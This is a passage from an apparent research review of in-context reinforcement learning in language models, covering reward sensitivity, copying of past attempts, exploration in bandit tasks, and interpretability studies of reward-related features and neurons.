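- If true rewards beat all three, the pair was reward-sensitive (14 pairs).

The 14 pairs are just under 10% of the 147 pairs that improved. This is a fairer comparison than their 4% share of all pairs, because most pairs showed no improvement and so couldn't have shown an effect of reward under these rules. The pairs that didn't improve probably include problems that a model already solved every time, where no context could help.

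Even that figure is hard to interpret, because the rules allow no margin for noise and count ties against the reward. If the rewards made no difference and there were no ties, true, random and flipped rewards would each be equally likely to do best, so true rewards would win at least a third of the time, or in about 49 of the 147 pairs. The actual count is far lower, most likely because many pairs ended in ties, for example when the model solved a problem every time under all the reward conditions. A tie like that doesn't show whether the model would use the reward on a harder problem.

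When attempts accumulated, half of the improvement on MBPP+ counted as reward-sensitive under the same rules, a very different result from the earlier one. Chance could produce a figure nearly that high, so neither count is a good measure of how much the reward matters. The average scores under each condition are more informative, and they suggest a small effect with considerable uncertainty.

### How much does the model copy?

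Kwon and colleagues also measured copying directly. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier attempts at a problem, generated 500 new programs, and counted how many had the same structure as an earlier one. Without seeing any attempts, the model matched one of the ten 16% of the time, because it tends to write similar programs. Seeing the attempts without rewards raised this to 34%.

They then followed the worst and the best of the ten attempts. The table shows how often the model reproduced each one.

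| What the model saw | Worst attempt | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| All ten attempts, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| True rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| True rewards, except that this attempt's was flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True rewards, with this attempt placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| True rewards, with a short written thought before the answer | 1.3% | 5.7% |

Every change in reward moved the rates in the direction we would expect if the model were learning from reward. Kwon and colleagues measured the size of the effect as the change in log-probability defined earlier, averaged over the attempt's tokens. Showing the worst attempt without a reward raised its average log-probability by 0.416, which multiplies the probability of each token by about 1.5 on average. Adding rewards changed that figure by at most 0.058, or 14% of the effect of showing the attempt.

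That 14% depends on the choice of comparison, because it measures how far the figure moved from the condition without rewards. Replacing a true low reward with a false high one raised the figure for the worst attempt from 0.360 to 0.474. That difference of 0.114 is 27% of the effect of showing the attempt. For the best attempt, the reward had a larger effect on the replay rate than the attempt did. Showing the attempt raised the rate by 0.7 points, and adding the true rewards raised it by another 1.2. These are small changes in rare events, but they don't support a general claim that the reward has only a seventh of the influence of the attempt.

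The clearest evidence that the model copies attempts in its context comes from a test in which Kwon and colleagues set every reward to 0. The model still reproduced one of the ten attempts about 27% of the time, compared with 30.5% under true rewards. The rate was about 30% when they told it not to imitate the repeated failures and to try a different direction, but fell to about 12% when they replaced the attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong. For this model, leaving the failed attempts out of the context reduced copying far more than marking them as failures.

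They also report that position matters more than reward, because moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised its replay rate from 3.0% to 13.2% (14.9% in the paper's appendix). But moving the worst attempt to the end hardly changed its replay rate. If position alone were responsible, both rates should have risen, so the model must also have been responding to either the best attempt's high reward or the quality of its program. Placing the best attempt last with a false low reward would show which, but none of the conditions they list does this.

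Kwon and colleagues also tested damaged attempts. Average scores on MBPP+ were about the same whether the context held the original attempts (0.245), attempts with their lines out of order (0.243), or attempts with a syntax error caused by a random token (0.242). Attempts at a different problem lowered the score to 0.122. The researchers conclude that the model uses the form of an attempt and its relevance to the task, and doesn't need its content to be correct. But it may be that none of these contexts helped much, since the same model failed to improve on 41 of 60 problems in the test with five fixed attempts.

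### Earlier experiments with wrong labels

Kwon and colleagues compare their result with a well-known finding about ordinary in-context learning. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues gave language models worked examples with randomly chosen labels, so a film review might be marked positive or negative regardless of what it said. Performance fell surprisingly little. The examples still showed the model what kind of text to expect, which labels were possible, and how to write the answer. In Kwon and colleagues' interpretation, a reward in the context works much like a label, and a wrong one reduces performance only slightly.

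Jerry Wei and colleagues qualified that finding in 2023 by flipping the labels consistently instead of choosing them at random. If every positive review is labeled "negative", a model can either follow the examples or rely on the word meanings it learned in training. In their tests, small models tended to ignore the flipped labels, while large ones could follow them. Larger models were also better at learning labels with no meaning of their own.

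The difference between random and flipped labels matters for rewards too. Random labels carry no information, so a model may do best to ignore them and rely on what it already knows. Consistently flipped labels carry as much information as true ones, but a model can use that information only if it overrides its expectations. If rewards work the same way, we can't infer how a large model would respond to flipped rewards from a small model's insensitivity to them.

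### Why do the two studies disagree?

Model size is therefore one plausible reason. The open models that Kwon and colleagues tested had 4 to 9 billion weights, and the commercial ones were small versions such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They say that models with more than 100 billion weights remain untested. Most of Song and colleagues' main results come from GPT-4.1.

Ability at the task also matters, and the models in the two studies differed widely on ScienceWorld, which both studies used. GPT-4.1 mini reached best scores in the 80s out of 100. Qwen-3.5-9B averaged below −30 in the tests with damaged attempts, because the game gives penalties of up to 100 points for serious mistakes. A model that almost always fails has few good actions to reinforce, so true rewards can't help it much. The form of the reward also differed. Song and colleagues gave a reward after every action,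 while Kwon and colleagues gave only the total for each past episode, so the model had to infer which actions had earned it.

Reasoning before the answer may be another factor. In most of Kwon and colleagues' tests, the model had to reply with only code or a single action. When they let it write a short thought first, it was more than four times as likely to reproduce the best attempt as the worst, whereas the two rates were almost equal without the thought. A model that replies immediately may follow the nearest example, while one that first writes about the earlier attempts has a chance to compare their scores.

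But reasoning didn't make an obvious difference everywhere. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini ran with a medium amount of thinking in the test with fixed attempts, and only 4 of their 120 pairs were classified as reward-sensitive. That classification has weaknesses, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks, but it doesn't support the idea that reasoning alone solves the problem.

*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) offers indirect evidence on the other side. The study tested four models on 32 programming problems that models often failed, and returned error messages and details of the failed tests after each attempt. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, improved steadily, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini improved less. But an error message contains much more information than a score, and the study compared the results with a single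 attempt, so some of the gain may come from having more tries.

The instructions are a weaker explanation. Song and colleagues told their models to seek higher rewards, but Kwon and colleagues report that rewards had little effect even when their prompts told the model to explore, exploit, or reason about the rewards.

Both studies may also be right about their own models. Kwon and colleagues limit their claim to models given the raw record of attempts and rewards. They exclude models trained specifically to learn from reward in context, as well as methods that first turn the record into written lessons. They also say they haven't fully tested rewards that conflict with what a model already prefers. Their experiment shows that improvement over repeated attempts needn't come from the reward, while Song and colleagues' results on unseen abstracts suggest that it sometimes does. Many attention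 heads, the components that control which earlier text a model uses, also respond to the reward labels. Settling the disagreement would require running Song and colleagues' loop on a large model, keeping the attempts and instructions the same and flipping only the rewards.

### When the model can't judge its own answer

A model can often check a program without seeing its score. *LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) used tasks in which the reward gives the model more information. In one of them, Banking77, a model sorts customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories. The prompt doesn't list the categories, so a sensible guess can be wrong. For example, a message about what someone needs for an identity check might seem to belong under "verify top up", but that isn't the correct label.

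The model guesses a label for one message after another, and after each guess it receives written feedback in its context on whether the guess was right. It never sees the correct label after a mistake. Every message is new, so the model can't improve by repeating an old answer to the same question. It has to apply what it learned from earlier messages.

Monea and colleagues tested the simplest form of in-context reinforcement learning, putting every past message, guess and reward into the context in order. After 10,000 messages, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on Banking77 had fallen from 17.2% to 10.4%, and the model had come to use a few labels for almost everything. The researchers attributed this to a lack of exploration and difficulty learning from negative rewards.

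Their first repair kept only the correct guesses and showed the model a random tenth of them for each new message. The changing selection made the model's answers more varied, so it found more of the labels, and accuracy on Banking77 rose to 66.0%. In a later version of the paper, showing the model all the correct guesses and making its choices more random worked almost as well on Banking77, at 64.8%, so the random selection was not essential on that task.

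The repair shows that a model can improve when its only feedback is reward, but a program outside the model uses the rewards to discard the mistakes. The model is left with a list of correctly labelled messages and learns from correct examples, just as GPT-3 did. Testing whether the model itself uses the rewards requires a context that contains both right and wrong guesses.

Monea and colleagues also ran that test, using random selections of past guesses. The table gives the final accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on Banking77 and on CLINC150, a similar task with 150 categories.

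| Past guesses in the context | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Right and wrong, no rewards | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Right and wrong, inverted rewards | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Right and wrong, true rewards | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Wrong only | 21.4% | 20.8% |
| Right only | 66.0% | 81.4% |

Past guesses helped even without rewards, by about 14 points on each task, which agrees with Kwon and colleagues' view that relevant examples are useful in themselves. True rewards added another 15 points on Banking77 and 19 on CLINC150, and beat inverted rewards by 18 and 13 points, respectively. These effects are much larger than those Kwon and colleagues found in a model of about the same size.

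The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Llama had no good way to learn the bank's labels except through the rewards, whereas a model reading its own programs has other evidence of their quality. The rewards were also given as words, and on ScienceWorld, flipping the rewards had a clearer effect when they were words. But the test is less controlled than the one with five fixed attempts, because each run produced its own guesses. A model misled by inverted rewards adds worse guesses to its context, so a small early effect could grow over thousands of messages.

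Monea and colleagues also tried tasks with abstract labels in place of descriptive ones, so that the model could no longer guess a category from its name. On that version of Banking77, keeping only the correct guesses raised Llama's accuracy from 2.0% to 45.4%. The model could hardly have known beforehand which labels went with which messages, so it must have learned this from its rewarded guesses, although the program was still filtering out the mistakes.

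Mistakes were the one kind of experience that Llama could hardly use. With only wrong guesses in its context, its accuracy stayed close to where it started on Banking77 and fell slightly on CLINC150. Adding wrong guesses to right ones, with true rewards on both, lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on each task. Ruling out one label out of 77 gives little information, so we wouldn't expect wrong guesses to help much. But a good learner could ignore them, whereas Llama did far better when a program removed them.

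## Do language models explore, or only repeat what has worked?

Monea and colleagues blamed part of Llama's failure on a lack of exploration. A slot machine with two levers shows how a learner that doesn't explore can get stuck. Suppose one lever pays 60% of the time and the other 40%. A purely greedy learner tries each lever once, then always pulls the one with the higher average payout. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the better lever fails on its first pull and the worse one pays. The better lever's average is then 0, and the worse lever's average will always stay above 0 because it has already paid once, so the learner never tries the better lever again.

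Each pull of the worse lever earns 0.2 less on average than a pull of the better one. Over 100 pulls, the expected regret of such a run is 99 × 0.2 = 19.8, compared with 10 for pulling levers at random. The regret grows by 20 with every further 100 pulls, and the learner never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake.

### Two strategies that go back

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, pulls the lever with the highest total of average and uncertainty bonus:

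average + α √(ln t / n).

Here t is the number of pulls so far, n is the number of pulls of this lever, and α sets how much the learner explores. Take α = 1, and suppose that after the unlucky start the worse lever has paid on its first two pulls and failed on the next two. The better lever's total is now 0 + √(ln 5 / 1) = 1.27 and the worse one's is 0.5 + √(ln 5 / 4) = 1.13, so the learner goes back to the better lever. UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) notes that this is the slowest long-run growth any strategy can achieve.

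Thompson sampling, which pulls each lever with the probability that it is the better one, also returns to the better lever. If the learner starts by treating all rates as equally likely, the better lever has a 1 in 6 chance of being pulled next after the unlucky start, and a 2 in 7 chance after the five pulls above. The chance never falls to zero, so the learner will eventually try the lever again.

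### GPT-4 and the five buttons

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the other four did so 40% of the time. On each of 100 turns, the model read a description of the task and the results so far, then chose a button.

The 32 prompt designs combined five either-or choices. The model pressed buttons or selected advertisements, and the instructions either hinted at the need to explore or didn't. The history was either a full list of results or a summary with each option's average result. The model was asked for either one option or a probability for each, and it either reasoned first or answered at once.

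One sign of a failure to explore is that the model never chooses the best button in the second half of a run. The table gives the share of such runs for GPT-4 and three algorithms, along with how often each chose the button with the best average so far. It also gives the median reward over runs, scaled so that always pressing the best button would earn 1 on average and never pressing it would earn 0.

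| Player | Never chose the best button in the second half | Chose the button with the best average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 76% | 0.55 |
| Greedy | 48% | 100% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, summary only | 60% | 99% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, gives probabilities | 0% | 45% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0.47 |

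With the basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button as often as the greedy learner did, but for a different reason. It chose the button with the best average only about half the time and tended to stay with one button for long stretches regardless of the averages. When it saw a summary of the averages, it became almost perfectly greedy and still abandoned the best button. Asking for probabilities prevented this, but GPT-4 then spread its choices too evenly and never concentrated on the better buttons.

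The reward column is misleading over such a short run. GPT-4 earned more than Thompson sampling with two of the failing prompts because many of those runs happened to settle on the best button early, while Thompson sampling was still giving up reward to test the other buttons. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the basic prompt to 500 turns, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button in more than 60% of runs, and its reward fell well below that of the two exploring algorithms.

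Only the last prompt in the table worked. It combined the hint, the summary and an instruction to reason, which the researchers repeated at the end of the prompt. Without the repetition, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in 30% of runs. In a longer test with 40 runs of 200 turns, the successful prompt failed in 3% of runs, and the same prompt with the full history instead of the summary failed in 12%. The difference is only about four runs, which is fairly weak evidence that the summary was essential. The difference between models is clearer, with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 doing worse than GPT-4 throughout.

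On an easier problem, with four buttons that gave a reward 75% or 25% of the time, GPT-4 avoided these failures with most prompts. It still behaved greedily, but that does little harm when the first few results usually show which button is best.

### Calculating the right choice and making it

A program outside the model had computed the averages in the successful prompt, so the model may have needed help with the arithmetic. Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) tested this in *EVOLvE* by doing even more of the calculation for the model. They compared Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two small Gemma models on 16 bandit tasks, each with 5 or 20 levers. They scored each system by its win rate, the share of comparisons with other systems in which it earned significantly more reward.

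Gemini 1.5 Pro had a win rate of 45.5% with the full history and 60.0% with a summary. In a third version, the prompt gave the two parts of the UCB formula for each lever, the average and the bonus. The model only had to add two numbers for each lever and pick the largest total. Its win rate was 59.6%, no better than with the summary, while UCB itself reached 90.6%. Arithmetic therefore can't be the whole problem. (A win rate depends on which other systems are in the comparison, so these figures rank the systems without measuring how much reward they missed.)

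Nie and colleagues also tracked how often each system had pulled the best lever. UCB had pulled it 33% of the time after 100 pulls and 65% after 1,000. Gemini 1.5 Flash, given a summary of past results, went from 9.3% to 10.7%, so 900 further results hardly changed its behaviour.

The second kind of task was film recommendation, where average ratings aren't enough because the best choice depends on the user. With the full history, Pro's win rate was 7.1% and Flash's was 0%. Giving the models a version of the UCB calculation for each user raised these to 64.3% and 46.4%. The outside calculation probably helped so much here because the models would otherwise have had to estimate each film's appeal from a long list of users and ratings.

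Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, examined where the decision goes wrong. They asked Gemma 2, with 27 billion weights, to write out the UCB procedure, calculate each button's value and act on the result. The model identified the right button in its calculation 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that button only 21% of the time and usually chose the best of the buttons it had already tried (58% of the time in the paper's results section, 64% in its introduction).

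In the same study, Schmied and colleagues tested whether models repeat an action because it has worked or only because it appears often in their history. They wrote artificial histories in which one of ten buttons appeared up to 100 times in a row, regardless of its reward. The smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion weights, chose the repeated button 96% of the time. The 27-billion-weight model chose it 14% of the time and mostly chose the button with the highest average reward. This supports model size as one explanation for why Song and colleagues disagree with Kwon and colleagues.

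Larger models still explored too little. In 50 turns with ten buttons, the 27-billion-weight model tried 65% of the buttons on average, and the 2-billion-weight model tried 40%. Both did almost all of their exploring in the first ten turns. Without written reasoning, every model tried only about a quarter of the buttons. When a program made the largest model try every button first, it performed almost as well as UCB, which suggests that it could use the rewards it saw and had fallen short mainly because it tried too few buttons.

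Leaving some buttons untried isn't always a mistake. With 20 buttons and 50 turns, trying each one once takes 40% of the game, and the larger Gemma models had lower regret than UCB. Fifty turns are too few to show whether their choices would have worked well in the long run.

### Models compared with people

People don't follow UCB either, so an algorithm may be too strict a standard. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave language models two tasks that psychologists had used with people. In the first, played by 45 people, each game lasted ten rounds and had two levers with fixed average rewards. The second, played by 31 people, had four levers whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds, so a poor lever could become the best.

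Zhang and colleagues fitted the same formula to everyone's choices. The probability of choosing lever k is proportional to

exp{β [Qₖ + φSₖ + ρLₖ]},

where Qₖ is the estimated reward, Sₖ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and Lₖ is 1 if k was the previous choice and 0 otherwise. A low β means that the player chooses more randomly. A positive φ means that the player seeks out uncertain levers, which psychologists call directed exploration. Suppose two levers have estimates of 5 and 4, and uncertainties of 1 and 3. If φ is 0, the first lever is more attractive. If φ is 1, the totals are 6 and 7, and the second lever wins because the player has more to learn from it. A negative φ makes a player avoid uncertain levers.

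In the two-lever task, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 chose more randomly than people and showed less directed exploration when they answered immediately. Asking them to think aloud brought all three closer to people. Reasoning models changed in the same direction when they had more time to think, and o3-mini then showed more directed exploration than people. Random variation in the models' output doesn't seem to explain this, because changing the setting that controls it didn't consistently change their strategies.

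The changing task was harder for the models. Even with more thinking, they showed almost no directed exploration, and the fitted φ for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 stayed negative, meaning that they avoided uncertain options. The models also settled on the options that looked best by about round 50 and adjusted only later, whereas people explored at a steadier rate and had the lowest regret. Akke and colleagues' models similarly avoided uncertain options.

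Thinking nevertheless reduced the models' regret substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came close to people on the changing task and did better than the standard algorithms, which assume the levers' averages never change. When Zhang and colleagues extended the fixed two-lever task to 300 rounds, the more advanced reasoning modes roughly matched UCB. So not every later model repeats the failures of 2024, at least on a fixed two-lever task.

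More thinking doesn't always produce the right amount of exploration. A second analysis measured how quickly each model reduced its exploration as evidence came in, on a scale where 0 means it never did and 0.5 is the best rate in the long run. GPT-4o mini was near 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 0.29 to 0.39 with more thinking, but o3-mini was above 0.5, so it settled too soon on options that did well early.

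### When the lever has a misleading name

Lever names don't affect how UCB plays, but Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) show in *Semantic Bandits* that the names can stop a recent reasoning model from exploring. They tested Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which have built-in reasoning modes, and OLMo-3.1-32B, which they prompted to reason. The three levers gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25.

The levers were sometimes named with random strings such as "f4tjo5" and sometimes called "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the misleading version, "Highest" gave a reward of 25 and "Lowest" gave 75. The table shows regret as a share of its maximum, so 0 means always choosing the best lever and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB scored 0.15.

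| Names of the levers | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Correct ranks | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Highest and lowest swapped | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

With meaningless names, Qwen and Gemini did as well as UCB. But this was an easy test, because each lever gave the same reward every time in these runs, so three pulls were enough to learn them all. When the names were misleading, trying each lever once would have shown that the names were wrong, yet Qwen and OLMo kept choosing badly for most of the game. In the clothing recommendation task, OLMo with swapped ranks reached a regret of 1.00, the worst possible score.

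These models hadn't necessarily ignored their rewards. A model that pulls "Highest" and receives 25 has no evidence that another lever pays more, so its mistake is not trying the others. When Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every pay-out, making them −25, −50 and −75, the models explored much more, and the names misled them less. The subtraction didn't change the gaps between the levers, so UCB would make the same choices as before once it had tried every lever. The models apparently treated positive rewards as good and negative ones as bad, whatever the other levers might pay, and so stopped searching after a positive one.

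The misleading ranks affected Gemini much less than the other two models, but other misleading names still affected it. In the clothing task, where the names drew on general knowledge about what would suit the user, its regret rose from 0.07 with helpful names to 0.56 with swapped ones. Each of these results comes from ten runs, so small differences between models mean little, but many of the effects of the names are large enough to be meaningful despite the few runs.

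### Learning from one casino to the next

A model can also revise its expectations about rewards from experience in its context window. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* tested this with GPT-3 in 2023. The prompt described a gambler visiting five casinos, each with its own pair of slot machines, and GPT-3 played ten rounds in each. The results from earlier casinos stayed in the context, but the new machines had new names and new average rewards, so the model couldn't look up which machine was better.

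This puts both loops of meta-learning inside one context window. The ten rounds in a casino are the inner loop, and the series of casinos acts as the outer loop, although the weights stay fixed. Remembering which machines paid in earlier casinos wouldn't help the model in a new one. To benefit from earlier casinos, it has to learn something that holds for slot machines in general.

In 500 simulations, GPT-3's regret fell during the first four rounds in a casino and then levelled off, and it also fell from one casino to the next. GPT-3 did worse than a greedy player at first, but after four casinos it matched the greedy player and did only slightly worse than UCB. In the paper's statistical analysis, the improvement across casinos was about a seventh as large as the improvement within a casino.

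Part of the change was in the rewards GPT-3 expected. Before the first casino, its average guess for a machine's reward was 545 points, and individual guesses varied by thousands. By the end, the average was 6.5 with a standard deviation of 4.4. The true averages came from a distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 8, so GPT-3 was still too optimistic but had learned roughly the right scale. Knowing the scale affects play because a gambler who expects hundreds of points will see a win of 5 as a disappointment rather than a good sign.

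GPT-3 also changed how it chose over the five casinos. At first it tended to avoid the machine it knew less about. This tendency weakened slightly, but the main change was that GPT-3 chose the machine with the better record more consistently. Learning to learn therefore made it greedier overall. That was reasonable in games of ten rounds with only two machines, where a long search loses more reward than it gains, but it might have been harmful with twenty machines and a thousand rounds.

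The experiment has no condition with false rewards in the earlier casinos, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rewards. A record of past games could also help by showing GPT-3 the task's format or examples of consistent play. The change in its expected winnings is harder to explain without the rewards, since nothing else in the prompt indicated their size.

### Games without instructions

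Bandit problems test exploration and little else. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests it in more complex tasks. A system plays unfamiliar games without being told the rules, the goal or what the controls do, and has to work these out by acting and watching what happens. The score depends on how many levels the system completes and how many actions it needs compared with people, so trying every action everywhere earns little credit even if it eventually finishes a level.

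People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September 2026, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. A harness is the program that connects a model to the game and controls what goes into its context window, and the Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods of managing the context. The result therefore depends heavily on how the system records earlier play, as well as on the model's weights.

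The scores of 0.50% and 62.7% come from models with different training, so the rise isn't a learning curve for any one of them. It is still good evidence of adaptation during play, because the weights stay fixed while a model plays, and a model without instructions can't finish games efficiently unless it finds out how they work and changes its actions accordingly. Training can improve this ability, as Lin and colleagues found with a small model on games it had never seen. Given GPT-6 Astra's score, the weak exploration of earlier or smaller models may not be a permanent limit of language models.

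But the benchmark can't show how much of this adaptation is due to reward, because the player can also learn from whether and how each action changes the screen. If pressing a key moves a block to the left, the player has learned what the key does without receiving any reward. It can use such observations to learn how the game works, guess the goal from the layout, and plan a route to it before completing a level. Completed levels, which are the reward, may confirm the guess and help with later levels, or they may add very little.

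Researchers could separate these possibilities by keeping the games and screens the same but hiding the signal that a level is complete, or giving it at random. This would be difficult to do cleanly, because the start of a new level reveals that the last one is over. A bandit is a much simpler game, but it tests learning from reward more clearly because the reward is the only thing to learn from. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of how well a model can find its way in an unfamiliar world.

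## Is there a learning algorithm inside the network?

Most of the experiments so far changed what a model read and recorded what it did, which rarely identifies the procedure behind its choices. To show that a network runs a particular learning rule, researchers need to find an internal quantity that matches a term in the rule, then alter it and see behaviour change as the rule predicts.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule, V ← V + α(r − V), updates the expected reward V by a fraction α of the prediction error r − V. If a lever gives a reward of 1, the error is 0.2 when the player expected 0.8 and 0.7 when it expected 0.3, so an internal quantity that matches the error must depend on the expectation as well as the reward. Artificially raising that quantity after a pull should make the model choose that lever more often, and lowering it should make the model choose it less often.

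### The temporal-difference error

The Rescorla–Wagner rule covers only immediate rewards. When rewards come several steps later, many reinforcement learning algorithms use the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from the current state s, r is the reward for the step it takes, and s′ is the state it reaches. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

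Suppose a player in a maze stands in a hallway with an estimated value of 0.5. It opens a door, receives no reward, and enters a room it values at 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the error is

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the hallway's value rises to 0.522. A learner that considered only the immediate reward would get an error of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and lower the value to 0.45. The TD rule raises the value because the player has reached a better place than expected. Over many episodes, a reward at the end of the maze raises the values of earlier and earlier steps, which is how the rule handles credit assignment.

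Q-learning, a common form of TD learning, keeps a value, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. It replaces V(s′) with the highest Q-value among the actions available in the next state.

### A signal like the TD error in Llama

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) looked for this error in Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. In the paper's simplest task, the model first chose left or right to reach an "Apple" or "Orange" state, which gave no reward. It then chose left or right again and received a reward. Unlike in the two-step task described earlier, the same moves always led to the same result.

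Each run had 30 episodes, and moves in the first seven were random. Over 100 runs, Llama often learned the best route, while a version with 8 billion weights performed roughly at chance. Q-learning described the large model's choices better than a rule that considered only immediate rewards. A rule that repeated frequent moves did worse than chance, which counts against simple copying. But with only four routes, each with a fixed reward, a model could also find the best one by looking through its context, without estimating values.

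Demircan and colleagues looked inside Llama by training a separate sparse autoencoder for each of its 80 layers. At each layer, Llama represents a token as 8,192 numbers, and a single concept can be spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild these numbers from a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Demircan and colleagues included runs in which the rewards or routes changed halfway through, because such surprises produce large TD errors. They then searched for features that rose and fell with the error of a Q-learning model.

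The feature that best matched the error was in layer 34 and had a correlation of 0.58 with it. Its activation jumped when Llama reached an unexpected state or received an unexpected reward. That correlation leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained, and a feature chosen as the best match from a large set will tend to look like a better match than it is. The effect of switching the feature off is therefore more informative, and Demircan and colleagues tested this in all three of their tasks.

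| Task | What Llama does | Correlation with the TD error | Effect of switching the features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | Chooses its own moves to earn reward | 0.58 (one feature) | It performs worse and behaves less like a Q-learner |
| Grid | Predicts the moves of a Q-learning agent | At least 0.75 (four features) | It predicts the moves less accurately |
| Graph | Predicts the next place on a random walk, with no rewards | 0.60 (best feature) | Accuracy falls from 24.3% to 18.9% |

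In the first two tasks, the researchers also switched off features that correlated little with the TD error. This had little or no comparable effect, so the damage wasn't just a result of interfering with the network. In the two-step task, when they set the TD feature to a strongly negative value instead of switching it off, later layers matched the Q-values and TD errors less well.

The grid task also tested whether Llama used the rewards. The agent had to cross a 5 × 5 grid, losing a point for each move and gaining one at the goal. Llama predicted the same moves better when it saw the true rewards than when it saw random ones, so it was not relying only on the pattern of moves. But Llama was predicting another learner's behavior, which is different from learning to earn reward itself.

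These results are good evidence that features resembling the TD error help Llama do the tasks, but weaker evidence that Llama updates values by the TD rule. The tests mainly show that removing these features does damage, and removing a feature that only recorded whether something important had just happened could do damage too. A stricter test would increase the activation of a TD-like feature after a left turn and check whether Llama became more likely to turn left again, then decrease it and check whether Llama became less likely to.

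The graph task shows that such signals don't depend on rewards. Its version of the TD error measures surprise about which places the walk will visit later. This matched Llama's features much better than surprise about the next place (0.60 against 0.18). Demircan and colleagues suggest that this kind of learning helps a model predict text by giving it a more general picture of the task. If so, training on prediction could produce some of the mechanisms of reinforcement learning, but finding them wouldn't show that a model was pursuing reward.

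The study examined one large model and trained the autoencoders separately for each task. It did not identify which parts of the network compute the signal.

### Attention heads that respond to reward

Song and colleagues, whose models improved over repeated attempts, also looked for signs of reward in the attention heads of Qwen3-32B. For each of 100 creative-writing questions, they put five earlier drafts in the context and gave each draft a random reward of 1 or 10. They measured each head's attention to each draft, then subtracted its attention to the same draft when all five rewards were 1.

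In the last 32 layers, 597 of 2,048 heads, or 29%, had a statistically significant correlation with the reward. Chance would produce about 5%, or 102 heads. Of the 597, 249 attended more to drafts marked 10 and 348 to drafts marked 1.

Because the rewards were random, better writing can't explain the pattern, so the labels must have changed where the heads attended. The effect on any one head may still be tiny. With 500 measurements per head, a correlation of about 0.09 is enough for significance but explains less than 1% of the variation in attention.

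Even a large effect wouldn't reveal a learning rule, because a learning rule specifies what the model does with a reward after reading it. A head that attends to a bad draft could help the model avoid it or copy it. Heads might also respond to the numbers 1 and 10 if they were page numbers, and researchers could test this by replacing the word "Reward" with an irrelevant one. Song and colleagues measured the heads' attention but did not switch the heads off to see whether the next draft changed. Kwon and colleagues found that changing the rewards had little effect on improvement, which can happen even if many of the model's heads attend to the rewards.

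### Neurons that track the model's chance of success

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) finds something like a TD error inside a single answer. It defines the value of a partly written solution as the model's chance of getting the right answer from there, and estimates that chance by letting the model finish the solution many times from the same point. If a paragraph raises the chance from 30% to 80%, its TD error is 0.5 without discounting.

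They trained small networks to read these quantities from the model's activations, then removed inputs until only the most useful remained. Fewer than 1% of the neurons predicted the value about as well as all of them did. The researchers call these "value neurons" and the ones that predict the TD error "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward.

Xu and colleagues switched off the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer of one model, and its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Switching off the same number of random neurons hardly changed it. When they tested factual recall with the value neurons in one layer switched off, accuracy barely fell on one set of questions and rose slightly on another. The value neurons clearly matter for solving the mathematics problems, but the difference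 from recall may only mean that long calculations are easier to disrupt. Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

When a program used the dopamine neurons to choose among four possible next paragraphs, accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when it chose at random.

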